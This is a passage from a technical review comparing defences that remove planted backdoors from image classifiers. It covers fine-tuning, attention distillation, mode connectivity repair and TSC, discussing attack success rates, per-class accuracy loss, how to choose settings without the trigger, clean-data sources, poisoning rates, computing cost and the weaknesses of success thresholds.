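| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 9.8 / +0.9 / 0.8 | 7.8 / −2.3 / 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 1.8 / −0.6 / 13.7 | 0.9 / −9.0 / 30.3 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | 9.0 / +2.0 / 9.0 | 9.5 / −3.1 / 19.0 |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 1.9 / +0.5 / 7.5 | 2.1 / +0.3 / 10.2 |
| Traffic signs, WaNet | 3.0 / +0.9 / 6.0 | 1.0 / +0.8 / 5.6 |

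The ASRs after the two repairs were never more than about 2 points apart, but NAD lost much more accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The last number in each cell shows damage that overall accuracy conceals. If A_c is the accuracy on class c, the loss for that class is

D_c = max(0, A_c^before − A_c^after).

With 100 equally common classes, a 30-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.3 points, and gains in other classes can cancel that. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so the worst of its 100 classes will look bad partly by chance. It is therefore fairer to compare NAD's 30-point loss with the 14-point loss after fine-tuning than with zero.

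These ASRs also overstate how well the repairs would work in practice, because Song and colleagues selected models in a way a real defender can't. They saved several versions of each model during the repair and kept the one with the highest clean accuracy among those with an ASR of 10% or less. Against the input-aware attack, neither fine-tuning nor NAD produced a model with an ASR that low on any of the three datasets.

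Repeated runs also gave inconsistent results. NAD met the limit in all three runs against BadNets, but against WaNet it did so in only one of three runs each on CIFAR-100 and traffic signs. All three runs started from the same backdoored model, so the variation came from the repair. The table averages only the successful runs, so the 9.5% for NAD against WaNet on CIFAR-100 comes from a single run and leaves out two failures.

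NAD did better in *SoK*, where it was among the best defences tested on MNIST and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 it left an average ASR of about 25% in convolutional networks, but the results varied widely between attacks. NAD reduced the ASR of simple patches and overlays to 1% or less, while Narcissus, which uses correctly labelled images, was much harder to remove. On ImageNet-1K, NAD severely damaged clean accuracy in every network. More than 73% of the defences that *SoK* surveyed had been tried on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, so such failures could easily go unnoticed.

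### NAD and MCR across studies

The next table gives results for MCR and NAD on CIFAR-10. The last three columns show ASRs in per cent. Each mean covers the attacks its study used, which in Li and colleagues' test include one on traffic signs. A dash marks a value that is missing or doesn't apply.

| Test | Endpoints or teacher | Network | Poisoning rate | Clean images | BadNets | Blended | Mean |
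| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCR, Zhao and colleagues | Two separately trained models, t = 0.1 | VGG-16 | 10% | 2,500 | 1.1 | — | — |
| MCR, Li and colleagues | The same model twice, t = 0.3 | WRN-16-1 | — | 2,500 | 4.7 | 64.3 | 25.6 |
| MCR, Pang and colleagues | — | ResNet-18 | 10% for BadNets | 2,500 | — | — | 3.0 |
| MCR, Peng and colleagues | Probably a model and its fine-tuned copy, t = 0.4 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 5% | 2,500 | 7.6 | 99.0 | — |
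| MCR, Peng and colleagues | As above | VGG-19 | 5% | 2,500 | 55 | — | — |
| NAD, Li and colleagues | Fine-tuned copy | WRN-16-1 | — | 2,500 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| NAD, Li and colleagues | Fine-tuned copy | WRN-16-1 | — | 500 | — | — | 35.9 |
| NAD, Xia and colleagues | Fine-tuned copy | WRN-16-1 | Mostly 20% | 2,500 | — | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| NAD, Xia and colleagues | Fine-tuned copy | WRN-16-1 | Mostly 20% | 500 | — | — | 6.4 |
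| NAD, Pang and colleagues | Fine-tuned copy | ResNet-18 | 10% for BadNets | 2,500 | — | — | 11.3 |
| NAD, Zhang and colleagues | Fine-tuned copy | PreAct-ResNet18 | — | 2,500 | 1.6 | 48.1 | 49.5 |
| NAD, Huo and Wolter | Fine-tuned copy | ResNet-18 | — | 2,500 | — | — | 12.0 |
| NAD, Song and colleagues | Fine-tuned copy | ResNet-18 | — | 2,500 | 3.8 | — | — |

Against the Blended attack alone, the attack success rate (ASR) after neural attention distillation (NAD) ranges from 2% to 48%. Much of this variation probably comes from fine-tuning rather than from the attention maps, because the results of fine-tuning alone vary in the same way. Fine-tuning left an ASR of 37% in Li and colleagues' small network and 94% in Zhang and colleagues' larger one. NAD then removed most of the remaining ASR in the small network and about half in the larger one.

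Comparing NAD with fine-tuning within each study avoids this problem. NAD's mean ASR was 30 points lower than fine-tuning's in Li and colleagues' original test, about 10 points lower in the tests by Pang and Zhang and their colleagues, and about 1 point lower in those by Xia and colleagues and by Huo and Wolter. NAD therefore had its largest advantage in the study that introduced it, and a defender shouldn't expect a gain of 30 points. The later results don't show that the original was wrong, because the tests differed. Xia and colleagues, for example, gave fine-tuning more training, which left NAD with little to improve on.

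The different endpoints may explain much of the spread in MCR's results. In Pang and colleagues' test, MCR lowered clean accuracy by 5 points and left a mean ASR of 3%. In Peng and colleagues' test against Blended, clean accuracy hardly changed and the backdoor survived almost intact. The path may have moved Peng and colleagues' model much less, which could also explain some of the spread. Removing a backdoor doesn't always lower accuracy, though, because Zhao and colleagues' repaired VGG model lost its backdoor and was more accurate than either endpoint.

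The table's 3.0% for MCR and 7.2% for NAD come from different studies with different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the two methods. Within Pang and colleagues' study, MCR left a lower mean ASR than NAD but lowered accuracy by 4 points more. Song and colleagues used the trigger to choose which model to keep, so their 3.8% isn't comparable with the other NAD results either.

### Choosing settings without the trigger

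Zhao and colleagues reported MCR results at different values of t for different networks, and Li and colleagues set NAD's β separately for each attack. A real defender has no triggered images to compare these settings on. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* points out that she can only tune a repair to protect clean accuracy. Tuning also requires setting aside some of her clean images for validation, which leaves fewer for the repair.

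Li and colleagues use clean accuracy to decide when to stop training, but it can be a very poor guide for choosing β. Wu and colleagues varied β on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate. High values severely reduced clean accuracy, while low values failed to remove the Blended backdoor. A defender who picked the most accurate model would therefore tend to pick one in which the trigger still worked.

The same problem arises when choosing the learning rate for fine-tuning or the position on an MCR path, because the settings with higher clean accuracy can also keep more of the backdoor. Choosing strictly by clean accuracy will often lead to the weakest repair or no repair at all.

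A defender could instead decide how much accuracy she is willing to lose and apply the strongest repair within that limit, as Min and colleagues suggest for PAM. This rule is better because it favours changing the model over leaving it alone. Lost accuracy can show that a repair has damaged the model too much, but it is a poor measure of how much of the backdoor has gone. In the tests by Song and colleagues on CIFAR-10, NAD lost 6.7 points of accuracy and left a BadNets ASR of 3.8%, while fine-tuning lost 0.6 points and left 3.0%. TSC lost more accuracy against Blended than against the input-aware attack, yet left a higher ASR against Blended.

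Evaluations can use fixed settings instead of choosing them for each test. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* used the toolkit's default weights for NAD, 500 or 1,000, on all three datasets. Peng and colleagues kept the same TSC settings for all their main classifier tests. Someone still needed triggers to find such defaults, but results with those defaults on new attacks and datasets show what a defender could expect.

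A defender could also plant a backdoor in a copy of the suspect model, adjust the repair until it removes that backdoor, and apply the same settings to the original. The defender could at least measure the attack success rate (ASR) of the planted backdoor, but settings that remove a backdoor triggered by a white square may not remove one that uses a Blended trigger.

### How much clean data, and from where

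The size of the clean set affected NAD more than it affected most pruning methods. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, smaller sets greatly increased NAD's loss of clean accuracy and made it worse at restoring the correct labels of triggered images. Two pruning methods, BNP and ANP, kept nearly the same accuracy on both measures, although ANP removed less of the backdoor when it had fewer images. This is probably because pruning changes less of the model, so it is less likely to overfit to a few images.

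Giving the amount of clean data as images per class can make tests on different datasets look more alike than they are. One hundred images per class is 2% of the training data for CIFAR-10, about 11% for the German traffic signs and 20% for Tiny-ImageNet. Repairs still tended to do worse on Tiny-ImageNet, so the larger share of clean data didn't make up for the harder task.

According to *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025), clean images from the same distribution as the training data preserve accuracy best but are less effective at removing backdoors. This fits the earlier explanation of why fine-tuning on familiar images changes a model little. Less familiar images cause more errors and so larger changes, which can disrupt both the backdoor and useful features.

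The paper proposes Guided Input Calibration, which makes the defender's images more like the original data, and reports that this improves repairs with several kinds of clean set. The method still requires images reasonably similar to the originals.

Unfamiliar images are riskier when the student learns from the suspect model's outputs than when it learns from true labels. This would explain the seemingly opposite result from Pang and colleagues, whose student learned from the backdoored teacher's outputs and kept much more of the Blended backdoor when it trained on photographs from Tiny-ImageNet. In this setup, an unfamiliar image that happens to resemble the trigger can teach the backdoor, whereas the same image with a correct label would work against it.

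Most repair studies take the clean set from the same dataset as the training data. If the finding about familiar images holds generally, a defender who uses images from elsewhere may keep less accuracy and remove more of the backdoor than in these tests.

### Low poisoning rates and repeated attacks

Wu and colleagues found that, for fine-tuning and NAD on CIFAR-10, the ASR after repair tended to rise at first and then fall sharply as the poisoning rate increased from 0.1% to 10%. A lower poisoning rate therefore did not always make the backdoor easier to remove.

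High poisoning rates can make a repair look better than it is. In tests of a clean-label attack at a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored model was already 99% accurate on the clean images used for fine-tuning, so the repair had little to correct. At 10%, accuracy on those images was only 92%, and fine-tuning changed the model's activations much more. Results for mode connectivity repair (MCR) against the SIG attack followed the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 10%, and Xia and colleagues mostly used 20%.

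*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* reports that varying the poisoning rate between 1% and 10% made little difference to most methods, though it did matter for FT-SAM. These results are pooled over eight attacks, four networks and three datasets, so they could hide a strong effect in a few combinations.

Low poisoning rates also make single tests less reliable. Wu and colleagues found that the choice of which images to poison clearly affected attack success at a 1% rate but had much less effect at 10%. A study that trains one backdoored model per attack may by chance get an unusually weak or strong backdoor, and repeating the repair won't reveal this. Song and colleagues repeated each repair three times but used a single backdoored model for each combination of dataset, network and attack. Pang and colleagues trained 14 models per attack, which shows the variation better.

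### Computing cost

*SoK* notes that papers on backdoor defences rarely report running time. Its 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each on average, but the methods and datasets were very different.

The number of training images processed is a rough way to compare the repairs covered here. The table assumes a clean set of 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and each method's published number of passes. The last column compares each total with ordinary training for 100 passes through all 50,000 images.

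| Repair | Passes through the clean set | Images processed | Share of ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAD, including its teacher | About 20 | 50,000 | 1% |
| Partly randomised student | 100 | 250,000 | 5% |
| MCR | 100 to 200 | 250,000 to 500,000 | 5% to 10% |
| TSC, three rounds | 1,215 | 3.0 million | 61% |

These counts leave out some work, such as running the teacher and matching neurons. For MCR, the largest omission is the second endpoint, which adds a complete training run if the defender trains a separate model for it.

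TSC takes a manageable amount of compute for a small classifier, but the amount grows with the clean set. A defender who has 20% of the training data and keeps the same number of passes would process more than twice as many images as in ordinary training. She might then do better to train a new model on the clean data. NAD takes so little compute that computing time is no reason to avoid it, although plain fine-tuning takes even less and often worked as well.

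### What a success threshold hides

Under the 15% limit that Peng and colleagues use, a model passes whether the trigger works on 14.5% of images or 0.5%. The model with the higher rate is much more useful to an attacker, who can often try again. If each attempt independently had a 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 80%. In practice, the attacker may do even better by finding images on which the trigger works and reusing them.

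The right threshold also depends on the task, so it is better to compare a model's ASR with that of an untampered model on the same triggered inputs. In Min and colleagues' tests, a CIFAR-10 model that never had a backdoor gave the attacker's label to less than 1% of triggered images, so an ASR of 14.5% would suggest that much of the backdoor remains. In Arora and colleagues' tests with film reviews, a clean model had an ASR of 41% for one attack, so it would fail a 15% limit.

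An ASR threshold also doesn't measure accuracy on triggered inputs, which *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* found to vary widely after repair, even for FT-SAM and SAU. Wu and colleagues found that the shortfall in this accuracy was smallest on CIFAR-10, followed by traffic signs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Part of this is ordinary error, since an untampered network is only 58% accurate on Tiny-ImageNet. But ordinary error can't explain the whole pattern, because an untampered network is 98% accurate on traffic signs, which is higher than on CIFAR-10.

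Combining the measures into one score creates a similar problem. BackdoorBench uses the defence effectiveness rate,

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1] / 2,

where ΔASR and ΔACC are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy. Suppose that one repair lowers the ASR from 100% to 15% and costs 3 points of accuracy, while another lowers it to zero and costs 18 points. Both score 0.91, although the first leaves a usable backdoor and the second may leave an unusable model.
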